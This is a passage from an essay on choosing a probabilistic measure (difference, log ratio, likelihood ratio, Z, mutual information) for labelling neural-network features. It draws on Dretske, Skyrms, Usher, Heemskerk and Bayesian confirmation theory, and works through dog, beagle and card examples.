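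Z = [P(C|F) − P(C)]/[1 − P(C)].

The numerator is d, and the denominator is the largest value d could have, given the base rate. So Z is the fraction of the distance from the base rate to a probability of 1 that the signal covers. For "dog", Z is 0.79/0.99, or about 0.80. When the signal lowers the probability of C, the denominator is P(C) instead, and Z is negative.

Adding an irrelevant alternative X to C, to form "C or X", leaves Z unchanged. "C or X" is false only when both C and X are false, which has probability P(¬X)P(¬C) before the signal and P(¬X)P(¬C|F) after it. The signal therefore raises the probability of "C or X" by P(¬X) times d, and the room above its base rate is P(¬X) times (1 − P(C)). Z is the rise divided by the room, so P(¬X) cancels.

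| | Dog and bicycle | Dog | Dog or bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that show it | 5 | 100 | 595 |
| Firings that fall on it | 4 | 80 | 81 |
| r, or PMI (bits) | 6.32 | 6.32 | 3.77 |
| Likelihood ratio | 83 | 396 | 67 |
| d | 0.040 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Z | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

"Dog or bicycle" covers almost six times as many inputs as "dog" and gains only one firing, but Z does not fall and d falls by only 5%. The likelihood ratio falls sharply. It was unaffected by excess generality in the first example only because the false-alarm rate was zero. With even a few false alarms, adding inputs that seldom make the feature fire lowers the ratio, because the hit rate falls and the false-alarm rate does not change.

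Z can also be written as 1 − P(F|¬C)/P(F). Because the firing rate P(F) is the same for every label, Z ranks the candidate labels for a single feature only by false-alarm rate, lowest first, while r ranks them only by hit rate, highest first. This explains their opposite faults. A label can be narrowed to leave out many Cs without lowering its r score, as long as its hit rate stays the same, and it can be broadened to include many other things without lowering its Z score, as long as its false-alarm rate stays the same. The likelihood ratio combines the two rates, so it penalises both changes when there are some false alarms.

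In the earlier example of a feature that fired on 20 beagles, 80 dogs and 95 animals, Z is 0.20 for "beagle", 0.80 for "dog" and 0.94 for "animal". The feature therefore counts as an animal feature under Z, as it does under d.

Z's indifference to irrelevant alternatives follows from a property that its supporters consider a strength. Crupi and Tentori (2010) point out in *Irrelevant Conjunction* that the problem also arises when evidence counts against a hypothesis. Suppose 4,000 of the inputs are indoor scenes but only 20 of the 100 firings fall on them, so firing lowers the probability of "indoors" from 0.40 to 0.20. If bicycles are irrelevant here too, firing lowers the probability of "indoors and bicycle" from 0.02 to 0.01. The measure d is then −0.20 for "indoors" but only −0.01 for "indoors and bicycle". By this measure, a scientist could keep reducing the disconfirmation of a hypothesis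 by adding irrelevant claims to it.

Crupi and Tentori hold that an irrelevant conjunct should reduce support but not counterevidence. They prove that none of the eight standard measures they list meets both demands, and that Z does. In the example, Z is −0.50 with or without the bicycle. They use the case of outright refutation to answer the objection that irrelevant conjuncts should dilute the effect of evidence in both directions. If a feature never fires on cars, its firing rules out "car and bicycle" as completely as it rules out "car", so adding the bicycle does not dilute the counterevidence.

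This is a reasonable argument about hypotheses, but for labels it has the awkward consequence that adding "or bicycle" to "dog" does not reduce the support. For any C, the value of Z for "not C" is minus the value for C. Firing counts against "no dog", and under Z it counts at least as strongly against "no dog and no bicycle". The negations of these are "dog" and "dog or bicycle", so firing supports "dog or bicycle" at least as strongly as "dog". Any measure that has this symmetry and prevents irrelevant conjuncts from weakening counterevidence will also ignore irrelevant alternatives in this way.

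### Nested contents and the most specific information

The measures l and Z reach their maximum exactly when Dretske's strict condition holds. The likelihood ratio is infinite when P(F|¬C) is zero, so that the signal never occurs without C, and Z is 1 when the signal makes C certain. By contrast, d is only 1 − P(C) when the signal makes C certain, which can be tiny if C was already probable.

Crupi and colleagues favour l and Z partly because both measures rank every case in which evidence proves a hypothesis above every case in which it does not, which fits their view of confirmation as an extension of deductive logic. But a signal that makes a content C certain also makes certain any broader content that C logically implies. In Dretske's example, a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is "not a circle" and that it is "a circle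 or a square". On l and Z, all of these contents tie for first place, except any that were certain before the signal.

The consequences are worse for a feature that is only fairly reliable. Suppose the feature that fires on 80 dogs fires on none of the dataset's 100 lighthouse pictures. "Anything but a lighthouse" then has a base rate of 0.99 and a posterior of 1. It scores higher than "dog" on l and Z, even though the feature also fails to fire on nearly everything else, but it scores only 0.01 on d.

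Dretske's distinction between digital and analog form picks out one content from a nested series. In *Sensation and Perception* (1981), an excerpt from his book, he says that a signal carries a piece of information in digital form if it carries no more specific information about its source. It carries its other information in analog form, embedded in something more specific. A photograph of a cup of coffee conveys that there is coffee in the cup, along with roughly how much there is and what the cup looks like. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" conveys the same fact without those details.

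Dretske illustrates the idea with a car that can travel at any whole number of miles per hour from 0 to 99, all equally likely. A device sounds one of four tones, depending on the speed, and the third tone sounds whenever the speed is from 25 to 49. The tone conveys that range in digital form. The speedometer shows the exact speed.

The third tone raises the probability of "25 to 49" from 0.25 to 1 and the probability of "exactly 43" from 0.01 to 0.04. Both are fourfold increases, so r gives the range and the single speed the same score. The tone also raises the probability of "25 or more" from 0.75 to 1, so l and Z give this broader range the same score as "25 to 49". On d, the correct range, "25 to 49", scores highest at 0.75, compared with 0.25 for the broader range and 0.03 for the single speed.

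Dretske's rule is to keep only the contents that the signal makes certain and then choose the most specific of them. The first step excludes "exactly 43", and the second excludes "25 or more". This gives the right answer for the tone. But for a feature that fires on 80 dogs and 20 other inputs, the most specific content that firing makes certain is "one of these 100 inputs", which just lists the cases in which the feature fires.

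### Restricting the candidates

Such a list causes trouble for every measure. If any set of inputs can count as a candidate content, the exact set on which a feature fires has a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, so no candidate can score better on d, r, l or Z. This is a form of the disjunction problem. In Jerry Fodor's version, a person's mental symbol for horses also occurs when the person sees a cow on a dark night. If the symbol means whatever it best correlates with, then it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person has made no mistake about the cow.

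Unlike "or bicycle", the alternatives in Fodor's problem are relevant, because cows on dark nights do set off the symbol. Adding them improves the fit, and changing the measure will not remove them. A theorist has to exclude them on other grounds. One obvious way is to allow only natural or simple concepts as candidates, which would admit "dog" and "horse" but not lists, arbitrary combinations or negations.

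This excludes "dog and bicycle", "anything but a lighthouse" and the list of 100 inputs. It also helps to separate labels that cover exactly the same inputs, which no measure calculated from the dataset can do. Nelson Goodman invented "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. If everyone examined the emeralds in a dataset before that date, "green" and "grue" fit them equally well. Crupi and Tentori mention Elliott Sober's reply, which relies on measures that favour the more probable of two hypotheses when both imply the evidence. A scientist can then favour "all emeralds are green" by giving it a higher probability at the outset. A researcher labelling a feature gets each label's base rate by counting inputs, and the counts for "green" and "grue" are the same, so only a restriction on the candidates can favour "green".

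Dretske relied on laws of nature to separate contents that always occur together. If all the spheres in some place are plastic only by accident, a nerve cell can carry the information that something is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. Restricting the candidates to natural concepts would not separate these contents, because both concepts are natural. Counts of inputs would not separate them either, because counts do not show which correlations are accidental.

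A preference for simplicity works well as a tie-breaker. It selects "dog" over "dog and bicycle", which r scores equally. But a complicated label will often score slightly higher by chance. The researcher then has to decide how large an increase in score justifies the extra complexity, and none of the measures determines that.

Even with a short list of natural concepts, a label can be too specific or too general. Suppose the candidates are "beagle", "dog" and "animal". The feature fires on 16 of 20 beagles, 80 of 100 dogs and 2 of 990 other animals, and it fires on inputs with no animal at the same rate as on those other animals. "Dog" is the natural description, and both d and l rank it first. But "beagle" and "dog" score equally on r, because the feature fires on 80% of each. "Dog" and "animal" score equally on Z, because the feature fires at the same rate on inputs without a dog as on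 inputs without an animal.

Now suppose all 20 of the firings on inputs without dogs fall on other animals. The feature still fires on 80% of dogs and only about 2% of other animals, so "dog" still seems the better description. But "animal" now has a posterior of 1, which gives it an infinite likelihood ratio, a Z of 1 and a d of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for "dog". "Animal" therefore scores higher than "dog" on all three measures. If "animal" were left off the list, "dog" would score highest on all three, even though the feature would be the same.

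## Which measure philosophical theories of content use

Philosophers who explain content in terms of probability either report a profile, which lists a signal's effect on the probability of every relevant state of the world, or select one state as the content. Most who report a profile use the log ratio, r, so they too have chosen a measure.

### Profiles

Brian Skyrms proposed the best-known profile in his 2010 book *Signals*. He studied simple systems in which a sender observes the world and a receiver acts on the sender's signals. For Skyrms, the content of a signal F is the vector, or ordered list,

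⟨log₂[P(S₁|F)/P(S₁)], log₂[P(S₂|F)/P(S₂)], …⟩,

where S₁, S₂ and so on are the states the world can be in. Each entry is the value of r for one state.

These states exclude one another, so "beagle", "dog" and "animal" cannot all be on the list. We can instead divide the earlier dataset of 10,000 inputs into four groups that don't overlap. The feature fires on all 20 beagles, 60 of the 80 other dogs, 15 of the 900 other animals and 5 of the 9,000 inputs with no animal.

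| | Beagle | Other dog | Other animal | No animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Posterior | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| r (bits) | 6.64 | 6.23 | 0.74 | −4.17 |

On Skyrms's account, the bottom row is the content of the firing. The amount of information in the firing is the average of that row weighted by the posteriors, about 4.97 bits. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy.

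Skyrms also had a rule for turning the vector into an ordinary proposition, which Birch explains in *Propositional content in signalling systems*. The proposition is that one of the states with a posterior above zero obtains. For this feature, that gives "beagle, other dog, other animal or no animal", which is true of every input. Without the five firings on inputs that show no animal, it would be "animal". The rule needs no measure of probability increase because it depends only on which posteriors are zero, but a single stray firing can make the proposition uninformative. Birch objects that the rule makes false content impossible, since the proposition includes every state in which the signal sometimes occurs and is therefore true whenever the signal occurs.

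Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, argues that the vector leaves out what a receiver needs, which is how probable each state now is. A receiver that knows this has no further use for knowing how much the probabilities changed, and the changes alone are not enough for it to decide what to do. In the table, r is slightly higher for "beagle" than for "other dog", but a receiver that had to bet on one should choose "other dog", which is three times as probable.

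The alternative is to treat the row of posteriors as the content. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that a signal still has a row of posteriors when it changes no probabilities, so it seems to have a content while carrying no information. He replies that people can learn from a forecast that the chance of rain is 50%, even where that is the usual chance, as long as other forecasts would have given a different chance. He concludes that there is probably no need to single out either list as the content.

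Scarantino agrees, and on his account the content of a signal includes both r and the posterior for every state. For example, firing supports "beagle" by 6.64 bits and raises its probability to 0.20, and it supports "other dog" by 6.23 bits and raises its probability to 0.60. He also objects that Skyrms's vector does not name the states, so two signals about different things could have the same content, although he accepts that Skyrms could add the names.

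In *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, Isaac (2017) defends a larger version of Skyrms's vector, with an entry for every combination of basic states, so "dog" and "animal" would each have their own entry. His evidence comes from work by John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy, who represented each word by a vector of its PMI with the words that occur near it in a large body of text. They tested whether words with similar meanings had similar vectors, using tasks such as the synonym questions in a standard test of English. The best representation they tried was a vector of PMI values with every negative value replaced by zero.

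The unmodified PMI vector did worst. Isaac attributes this to limited data, since two words may never occur together just because the sample is too small, which gives them a large negative PMI. He notes that the modified vector led by more when Bullinaria and Levy used less text. He also takes the results as evidence against using posteriors as the content, because vectors of posteriors did less well. But these tasks compared one word's whole vector with another's, so the results support using log ratios to compare vectors, and do not show that the largest entry in a vector is what the word means.

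### Whether a profile avoids the choice

Scarantino's profile contains r but is neutral between the measures. Dividing a state's posterior by its unlogged ratio gives its base rate, and d, r and l can all be calculated from the base rate and the posterior. For "beagle", 6.64 bits is a factor of 100, so the base rate is 0.20/100 = 0.002. Base rates and posteriors can be added across mutually exclusive states, so both can also be calculated for "dog" and "animal" from the profile. A profile that listed d with each posterior would contain the same information.

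Skyrms's row of log ratios is not neutral in this way. The unlogged ratio is 100 for "beagle" and 75 for "other dog". The ratio for "dog" is an average of the two, weighted by the proportions of dogs that are beagles and other dogs, but the row does not include those proportions. They can be calculated from Isaac's larger vector, which lists a ratio of 80 for "dog". That is a fifth of the way from 75 to 100, so a fifth of the dogs must be beagles. The same calculation on other pairs of states gives all the base rates, provided the signal changes at least one probability. A row of posteriors alone contains no base rates, so it cannot be used to calculate any measure of increase.

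A theorist can therefore avoid choosing a measure by reporting enough numbers, but only until someone names a content. In Isaac's smoke example, the vector's entry for fire is large, and he takes this to be the sense in which smoke means fire. That step relies on r, although he adds that smoke also means danger and low visibility. Similarly, a researcher who scores a feature against a thousand concepts and lists the top ten has to choose a measure to rank them, and r, d and l can each rank a different concept first.

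Some purposes don't require naming a single content. A receiver can use all the posteriors to work out which action has the best expected result, and a researcher can compare two features by their profiles. But a label is meant to describe a feature in a word or two, so a researcher who labels a feature from its profile must still choose which content to name.

### Scarantino's reasons for the log ratio

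Scarantino gives two reasons for using r to measure the increase. It satisfies the relevance requirement, and it is the pointwise form of mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's information theory. But d and l also satisfy the relevance requirement, so only the second reason can favour r over them.

The surprisal of a state is −log₂ of its probability. It is zero for a state with a probability of 1 and higher for rarer states. Isaac derives r by subtracting a state's surprisal after the signal from its surprisal before the signal. "Dog" has a surprisal of 6.64 bits at its base rate of 0.01 and 0.32 bits at its posterior of 0.80, so r is 6.32 bits. Shannon's mutual information is the average of r over all pairings of signals and states.

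Dretske had already tried to derive a measure for individual signals from Shannon's theory. He started with the surprisal of a state and subtracted the average uncertainty about the source that remains after the signal. Scarantino points out that this remaining uncertainty is the same whichever state we ask about, so Dretske's measure cannot reflect how strongly the signal is connected to each one. It always ranks the rarest state first, so in the table above it would rank "beagle" first even if the feature had never fired on a beagle.

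However, Dretske's measure also averages to mutual information, since one standard definition of mutual information is the average surprisal before the signal minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. So averaging to mutual information is not enough to single out r. The relevance requirement does exclude Dretske's measure, because that measure can be positive for a state that the signal makes less probable.

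Even if Shannon's theory does favour r, it only measures how much information a signal carries about each state. It justifies saying that the firing carries 6.64 bits about "beagle" and 6.32 bits about "dog", but not that the feature represents whichever concept has the most bits. Scarantino does not say this either, since he reports every state, and he calls his choice of r provisional. (The philosopher Peter Milne has defended r on other grounds.) Anyone who uses r to pick a label needs a further argument, and must also accept that "dog" ties with "dog and bicycle".

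### Selecting by hit rate

Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* examines three theories that do select a content. The simplest, proposed by Robert Rupert in 1999, holds that a mental state represents a natural kind, such as a species or a chemical element, if members of that kind are more efficient at causing the state than members of any other natural kind. In probabilistic terms, the content is the natural kind with the highest hit rate.

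For the feature, the hit rate is 1.00 for "beagle", 0.80 for "dog" and 0.095 for "animal". On Rupert's theory, the feature represents dogs if species are natural kinds but breeds are not, because "beagle" is then not a candidate. If breeds are natural kinds too, it represents beagles. The theory can give the more sensible label, but only because it restricts the candidates to natural kinds, since ranking by hit rate is the same as ranking by r.

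Marius Usher's theory, from 2001, has two conditions, both of which he states in terms of mutual information. As Artiga and Sebastián report them, a signal F represents C if, for every rival content C′ and every rival signal F′,

log[P(F|C)/P(F)] > log[P(F|C′)/P(F)]

and

log[P(C|F)/P(C)] > log[P(C|F′)/P(C)].

Although Usher calls these quantities mutual information, each is the pointwise value for one signal and one content. P(F) is the same on both sides of the top inequality, and P(C) is the same on both sides of the bottom one, so the conditions reduce to

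P(F|C) > P(F|C′) and P(C|F) > P(C|F′).

Comparing rival contents therefore means comparing hit rates. Comparing rival signals means checking whether C is more probable given this signal than given any other. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate the second comparison with a group of neurons that responds to all mammals. Even if dogs activate this group more reliably than any other mammal does, the group doesn't represent dogs if activity in another group makes the presence of a dog more probable.

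The choice of measure affects only the comparison between contents, because d, r and l always agree on which signal best indicates a given content. With r, "beagle" is the only one of the three labels that the feature could represent, and the feature represents it if no other feature in the network gives "beagle" a posterior of 0.20 or more. Suppose another feature fires on ten beagles and nothing else. "Beagle" then has a posterior of 1 given that feature, so the original feature no longer represents beagles. It doesn't represent dogs or animals either, because both have lower hit rates than beagles.

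Usher's theory also has trouble with nested concepts. If the list includes "dog", "beagle" and "dog other than a beagle", the hit rate for "dog" is a weighted average of the other two, so at least one of them must be at least as high. "Dog" therefore can never satisfy the strict inequality, however the feature behaves. This problem does not arise if the candidates exclude one another, as dogs, wolves and cats do. But a theorist who leaves all the breeds off the list has already decided that the feature's content is no more specific than "dog".

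Chris Eliasmith's theory, which he has developed since 2000, is less definite about the measure. He holds that a neural response represents whatever is causally linked to it and has "the highest statistical dependence" with it under all stimulus conditions. He counts dependence in both directions, so both the hit rate and the posterior matter. For the feature, "beagle" has the highest hit rate but "animal" has the highest posterior. Multiplying the two measures would favour "dog", which scores 0.64, compared with 0.20 for "beagle" and 0.09 for "animal". Artiga and Sebastián regard Usher's theory as a precise statement of Eliasmith's idea, which would make "beagle" the only possible content, but the phrase "highest statistical dependence" does not settle whether to read him their way or to multiply the measures.

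### Selecting by average mutual information

One way to measure dependence under all conditions is to use mutual information instead of its pointwise form, PMI. Mann (2025), in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, distinguishes three quantities: PMI relates one sign to one state, relative entropy relates one sign to a set of states, and mutual information relates a set of signs to a set of states. In his example, a light turns green whenever a fair coin lands heads and red whenever it lands tails. All three quantities are then 1 bit, which makes them easy to confuse.

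For a feature and a concept, the signs are firing and not firing, and the states are that the concept applies and that it does not. Mutual information is therefore an average over four pairings. For "dog", they are:

| | Probability | PMI (bits) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, dog | 0.008 | 6.32 | 0.0506 |
| Fires, no dog | 0.002 | −2.31 | −0.0046 |
| Does not fire, dog | 0.002 | −2.31 | −0.0046 |
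| Does not fire, no dog | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.0114 |
| Total (mutual information) | | | 0.0528 |

Mutual information, which is the average PMI, is 0.014 bits for "beagle", 0.053 for "dog" and 0.029 for "animal". "Beagle" has the highest PMI with firing, but the two occur together on only 0.2% of inputs, so this adds little to the average. Shannon's theory therefore includes one measure that is highest for "beagle" and another that is highest for "dog".

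Average mutual information can rank contents differently from both d and l. In this dataset, d ranks "animal" first, but mutual information does not. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 images, l ranks "animal" first, but mutual information ranks "dog" first, with 0.21 bits against 0.12 for "animal" and 0.10 for "beagle". Mutual information also handles irrelevant additions well, falling in the bicycle example from 0.053 bits for "dog" to 0.002 for "dog and bicycle" and 0.027 for "dog or bicycle".

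Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, uses this average to define content. On his theory, maxMI, a representation's content is whichever candidate in a limited set shares the most mutual information with it. The role that the representation's part of the brain plays in an ability, such as recognising faces, determines the set. In a simplified example, the candidates for a neuron that helps people tell faces apart are the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears and the width of the mouth. The neuron represents whichever of these shares the most mutual information with its activity. If several tie, they all belong to its "content profile".

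Heemskerk contrasts maxMI with Nicholas Shea's weaker notion of information, on which any change in probability is enough to carry information. Shea wants to explain why evolution or learning preserved a representation, and even a loose correlation may be enough for that. Heemskerk wants to explain how a brain performs a task with the information it has. He argues that neuroscientists already assume maxMI when they investigate what a cell represents.

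If the candidates are whether there is a beagle, whether there is a dog and whether there is an animal, maxMI selects whether there is a dog. But mutual information does not determine whether firing means "dog" or "no dog", because swapping the two only reorders the rows in the table and leaves the total unchanged. Mutual information is also never negative, so it does not satisfy the relevance requirement. To conclude that firing means "dog", we have to check separately that firing raises the probability of a dog.

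This extra step is easy when there are only two answers, but maxMI tends to select questions with more, because splitting an answer into more specific ones can never reduce the mutual information. For instance, the mutual information is 0.053 bits for whether there is a dog, and 0.057 bits for which of "beagle", "other dog", "other animal" and "no animal" applies. If the second question is on the list, maxMI selects it, and we then have to decide which of its four answers firing indicates. "Beagle" has the highest r and "other dog" has the highest d, so we still have to choose between r and d unless the function of the system rules out the more detailed question.

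### Content and use

Any statistical measure a theorist uses can also pick out the wrong content. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Predators that avoid bees avoid droneflies too. Suppose the brain state that makes a predator keep away is slightly more likely when the predator meets a dronefly than when it meets a bee, perhaps because bees have evolved to look less like typical bees. Then, on Usher's account, the state cannot represent bees. But if it represents droneflies, it is hard to explain why the predator avoids harmless food.

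Changing the measure would not help. If droneflies have the higher hit rate and are at least as common as bees, they score higher on d and l as well as r. Artiga and Sebastián also object that such theories make content depend on how common things are. Rupert seems willing to accept the statistical answer in a similar case, where the state a female animal uses to choose a mate correlates better with males of another species. But that answer makes it hard to explain the female's behaviour and why the state exists at all.

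An alternative is to look at what the signal is used for. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, distinguish two kinds of content and regard both as useful. Informational content is the list of the states' posterior probabilities, provided the signal changes at least one of them. Functional content depends on which states help explain why senders and receivers keep using the signal as they do. Suppose a sender uses a different signal for each state, but the receiver always responds with the worst possible action. The signals have as much informational content as they would if the receiver always responded well, but they have no functional content.

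To find the functional content, Shea and colleagues first check that the system is in an equilibrium that some selection process maintains, and that the receiver responds differently to this signal than to at least one other. They then calculate each party's baseline, the average payoff it would get if the receiver acted as well as it could while ignoring all signals. A state is part of the signal's functional content if the signal sometimes occurs in that state and both parties then do better than their baselines. The result is another vector whose entries add up to 1, but each entry shows how much a state contributes to keeping the signal in use, not how probable that state is.

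The state that matters most to a signal's use may not be the one whose probability the signal raises most. Godfrey-Smith describes a signal that greatly raises the probability of one state and hardly affects that of another, but persists because of its link with the second. Likewise, a monkey's alarm call can be about snakes even if most calls are false alarms, as long as the correct calls explain why monkeys still respond. Skyrms and Barrett (2018), in *Propositional Content in Signals*, also connect content with settled practice, holding that propositional content emerges as a signalling process settles into a pattern.

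We could extend this definition to a network by treating the layer that contains the feature as the sender, the later layers as the receiver, and training as the selection process. Suppose training rewards the network for separating dogs from everything else, and the feature's firing makes the later layers answer "dog". The firings on the 20 beagles and 60 other dogs improve the network's performance, and the other 20 firings make it worse, so the functional content is "dog". If training had instead rewarded the network for detecting animals, and firing made it answer "animal", the 15 firings on other animals would also have helped, and the functional content would have been "animal". The counts could be the same in both cases, so no measure that uses only those counts could distinguish them.

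Functional content still comes in degrees. If a snake call has also given monkeys some protection from wild dogs, wild dogs are part of its functional content. Any contribution is enough to count, just as any increase in probability is enough on the bare probability-raising account. A theorist who wants the call to mean only "snake" has to say how much a state must contribute to be included.

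## Is there a principled choice of measure?

Confirmation theorists have spent decades looking for premises that single out one measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and several claim to have succeeded. Such a premise can settle what a signal represents only if it is plausible for evidence in general and also when the evidence is a signal and the hypothesis is one of the signal's candidate contents.

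### Arguments that depend on the measure

*The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity* (Fitelson, 1999) examines seven well-known arguments from Bayesian confirmation theory and shows that the validity of each depends on the measure. For example, the reply to the problem of irrelevant conjunction fails with r. The arguments about ravens and the limits of induction depend on the measure in different ways.

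Carl Hempel's ravens paradox uses the fact that "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A white shoe is a non-black non-raven, so it seems to confirm the second statement and therefore the first. Paul Horwich and other Bayesians accept this but say that a black raven confirms the hypothesis far more. As Brössel explains, this reply needs a measure on which evidence supports a hypothesis more when it gives the hypothesis a higher posterior probability.

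Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, and someone picks an object at random from a million, of which 100 are ravens and 900,000 are not black. If the hypothesis is false, half the ravens are not black. A black raven is twice as likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true, so finding one raises its probability to 0.67. A non-black non-raven has 900,000 chances in a million of turning up if the hypothesis is true and 899,950 if it is false, so finding one raises the probability only to 0.50001. The black raven scores far higher on d, r and l. But the two observations score the same on covariance, one of the measures Rudolf Carnap considered. Covariance multiplies the change in the hypothesis's probability by how common such objects are, and non-black non-ravens are so much more common that this makes up for their tiny effect, so Horwich's reply fails with this measure.

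Karl Popper and David Miller argued that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. Donald Gillies defended a version of the argument that uses the measure d. Any hypothesis C is equivalent to the conjunction of "C or F" and "C or not F". The evidence F logically implies "C or F", so F's support for that part is purely deductive. The remaining part, "C or not F", becomes less probable given F.

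Take the feature that fires on 80 of the 100 dogs in a dataset of 10,000 inputs and on 20 other inputs. Firing raises the probability of "dog or firing" from 0.012 to 1, a rise of 0.988. It lowers the probability of "dog or no firing" from 0.998 to 0.80, a fall of 0.198. The sum of the two changes is 0.79, which is d for "dog". The support for "dog" therefore looks like deductive support minus some counterevidence, with no inductive support left over. With r, the two changes are 6.38 and −0.32 bits, which add up to 6.06 and not to the 6.32 bits for "dog". With l, the score for "dog or firing" is infinite. The subtraction works only with d. (Even someone who uses d can deny that "dog or no firing" is the part of "dog" that goes beyond the evidence.)

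Brössel quotes Fitelson's tentative conclusion that there are compelling reasons to prefer d to r, but none in the literature to prefer d to l. A Bayesian could then have adopted d and kept all seven arguments. Brössel ruled this out by adding two more arguments, each with its own requirement.

Fitelson later proposed the Logicality requirement. If confirmation theory is to extend deductive logic, no evidence can support a hypothesis better than evidence that implies it, so every implied hypothesis must get the maximum score. The philosopher Franz Huber proposed the other requirement, Continuity. He measures how informative a hypothesis is by 1 − P(C), so less probable hypotheses are more informative. Continuity requires the more informative of two hypotheses to score higher whenever its posterior is equal, or lower by a small enough margin. As evidence accumulates and the posteriors of the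 true hypotheses approach 1, a measure that satisfies Continuity eventually gives the most informative true hypothesis the highest score.

| Requirement | d | r | l | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant conjunct reduces support | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An irrelevant conjunct reduces counterevidence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Evidence that gives a higher posterior gives more support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
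| Logicality | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Brössel considers nine measures and proves that no measure can meet every requirement. If the evidence implies two hypotheses and one is more informative, Logicality requires the evidence to confirm both equally, but Continuity requires it to confirm the more informative one more strongly. Someone who wants a single measure that fits as many of the arguments as possible can choose d and give up Logicality, or l and give up Continuity.

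For content, this conflict is easier to resolve. Dretske's third tone, which sounds when a car is travelling at 25 to 49 miles per hour, makes both "25 to 49" and "25 or more" certain. Logicality requires these contents to tie, but Dretske's rule selects the more specific one. Continuity extends his rule to signals that are not perfectly reliable. Suppose the tone gives "25 to 49" a posterior of 0.999 and "25 or more" a posterior of 0.9999. The likelihood ratio is 2,997 for the narrower range and 3,333 for the broader one, so l favours the broader range even though its posterior is less than 0.001 higher. Both d and r favour the narrower one. Requiring implied contents to score highest therefore makes sense for an inductive logic but not for a theory that has to name one content.

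### Swapping the signal and the content

Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, tried to narrow the field with simpler considerations. They asked whether a measure should have any of four symmetries:

- Evidence symmetry: F supports C exactly as much as the absence of F counts against C.
- Hypothesis symmetry: F supports C exactly as much as F counts against "not C".
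- Commutativity: F supports C exactly as much as C supports F.
- Total symmetry: F supports C exactly as much as the absence of F supports "not C".

The main example is a card drawn at random from a standard deck. Learning that it is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but learning that it is not the seven of spades reveals almost nothing about its colour, so evidence symmetry and total symmetry both fail. Learning that the card is black is only weak evidence that it is the seven of spades, which counts against commutativity.

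| Evidence and hypothesis | d | r (bits) | l (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of spades, for "black" | 0.50 | 1 | infinite |
| Not the seven of spades, for "black" | −0.0098 | −0.029 | −0.057 |
| Black, for "seven of spades" | 0.019 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Seven of spades, for "not black" | −0.50 | minus infinity | minus infinity |

They found no counterexample to hypothesis symmetry and tentatively accepted it because there is "only so much credence to pass around". If "black" gains credence, "not black" must lose the same amount. Of the five measures they compared in detail, only d and l have this symmetry and lack the other three. The ratio measure fails both because it is commutative and because it lacks hypothesis symmetry.

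Commutativity is a much weaker objection to r as a measure of information. Learning that the card is the seven of spades lowers the surprisal of "black" from 1 bit to 0. Learning that it is black lowers the surprisal of "seven of spades" from 5.7 bits to 4.7. Both drops are 1 bit, but the first is all of the original surprisal and the second is less than a fifth of it. This difference in proportion may explain the intuition that "seven of spades" is better evidence for "black" than "black" is for "seven of spades". Mutual information is symmetric by definition, so its pointwise form should be too. Eells and Fitelson themselves allow, when discussing Carnap's covariance measure, that such symmetries may be desirable in a measure of mutual dependence.

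This removes an objection to r but gives no argument for it. Covariance is also commutative, and for a single feature it ranks labels in the same order as d. A theorist who insists on commutativity can therefore still choose covariance and get "animal" where r gives "beagle". Also, a vervet's call represents an eagle, but the eagle does not represent the call, even though each raises the probability of the other by the same factor. No commutative measure can explain this asymmetry.

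The argument for hypothesis symmetry does not apply to information either. Firing raises the probability of "dog" by 0.79 and lowers that of "no dog" by 0.79, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. Surprisals have no fixed total, so the surprisal of "dog" can fall by 6.32 bits while that of "no dog" rises by 2.31 bits.

Evidence symmetry should fail for content as it does for evidence. For example, the probability of a dog rises from 0.01 to 0.80 when the feature fires, but falls only to 0.002 when it does not. However, d, r and l all lack evidence symmetry, so rejecting it does not help to choose between them.

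### Milne's axioms for the ratio measure

The most direct case for r is a proof. Milne (1996), in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*, set out five conditions and argued that only r meets them all. In the terms used here, they are roughly as follows:

- The measure satisfies the relevance requirement.
- It depends only on the probabilities of F, C and their logical combinations.
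- If two signals are equally common overall, the one with the higher hit rate scores at least as high. If they have the same hit rate, the one that is rarer overall scores at least as high.
- The score for two signals together depends in a regular way on the score for one and on what the other adds once the first is known. If the total is zero, the two contributions cancel.
- If two hypotheses make a signal equally probable, it supports them equally.

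Huber (2008), in *Milne’s Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, showed that Milne's argument depends heavily on the last condition. The likelihood ratio meets the other four. Huber rewrote the conditions to compare the hit rate with the false-alarm rate, P(F|¬C), instead of the overall rate, P(F), which Milne had used. The revised last condition requires two cases to score the same if they have the same hit rate and the same false-alarm rate. Almost the same proof then shows that l is the only measure that meets all five revised conditions.

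So r and l both take the logarithm of a ratio with the hit rate on top, and they differ only in what goes underneath. Huber concludes that proofs of this kind describe what each measure focuses on, but cannot show what anyone should focus on. (He does defend Milne against Fitelson's objection that the proof needs a continuous range of probabilities. A measure has to apply to every possible assignment of probabilities, and there are infinitely many of those even for one small set of propositions.)

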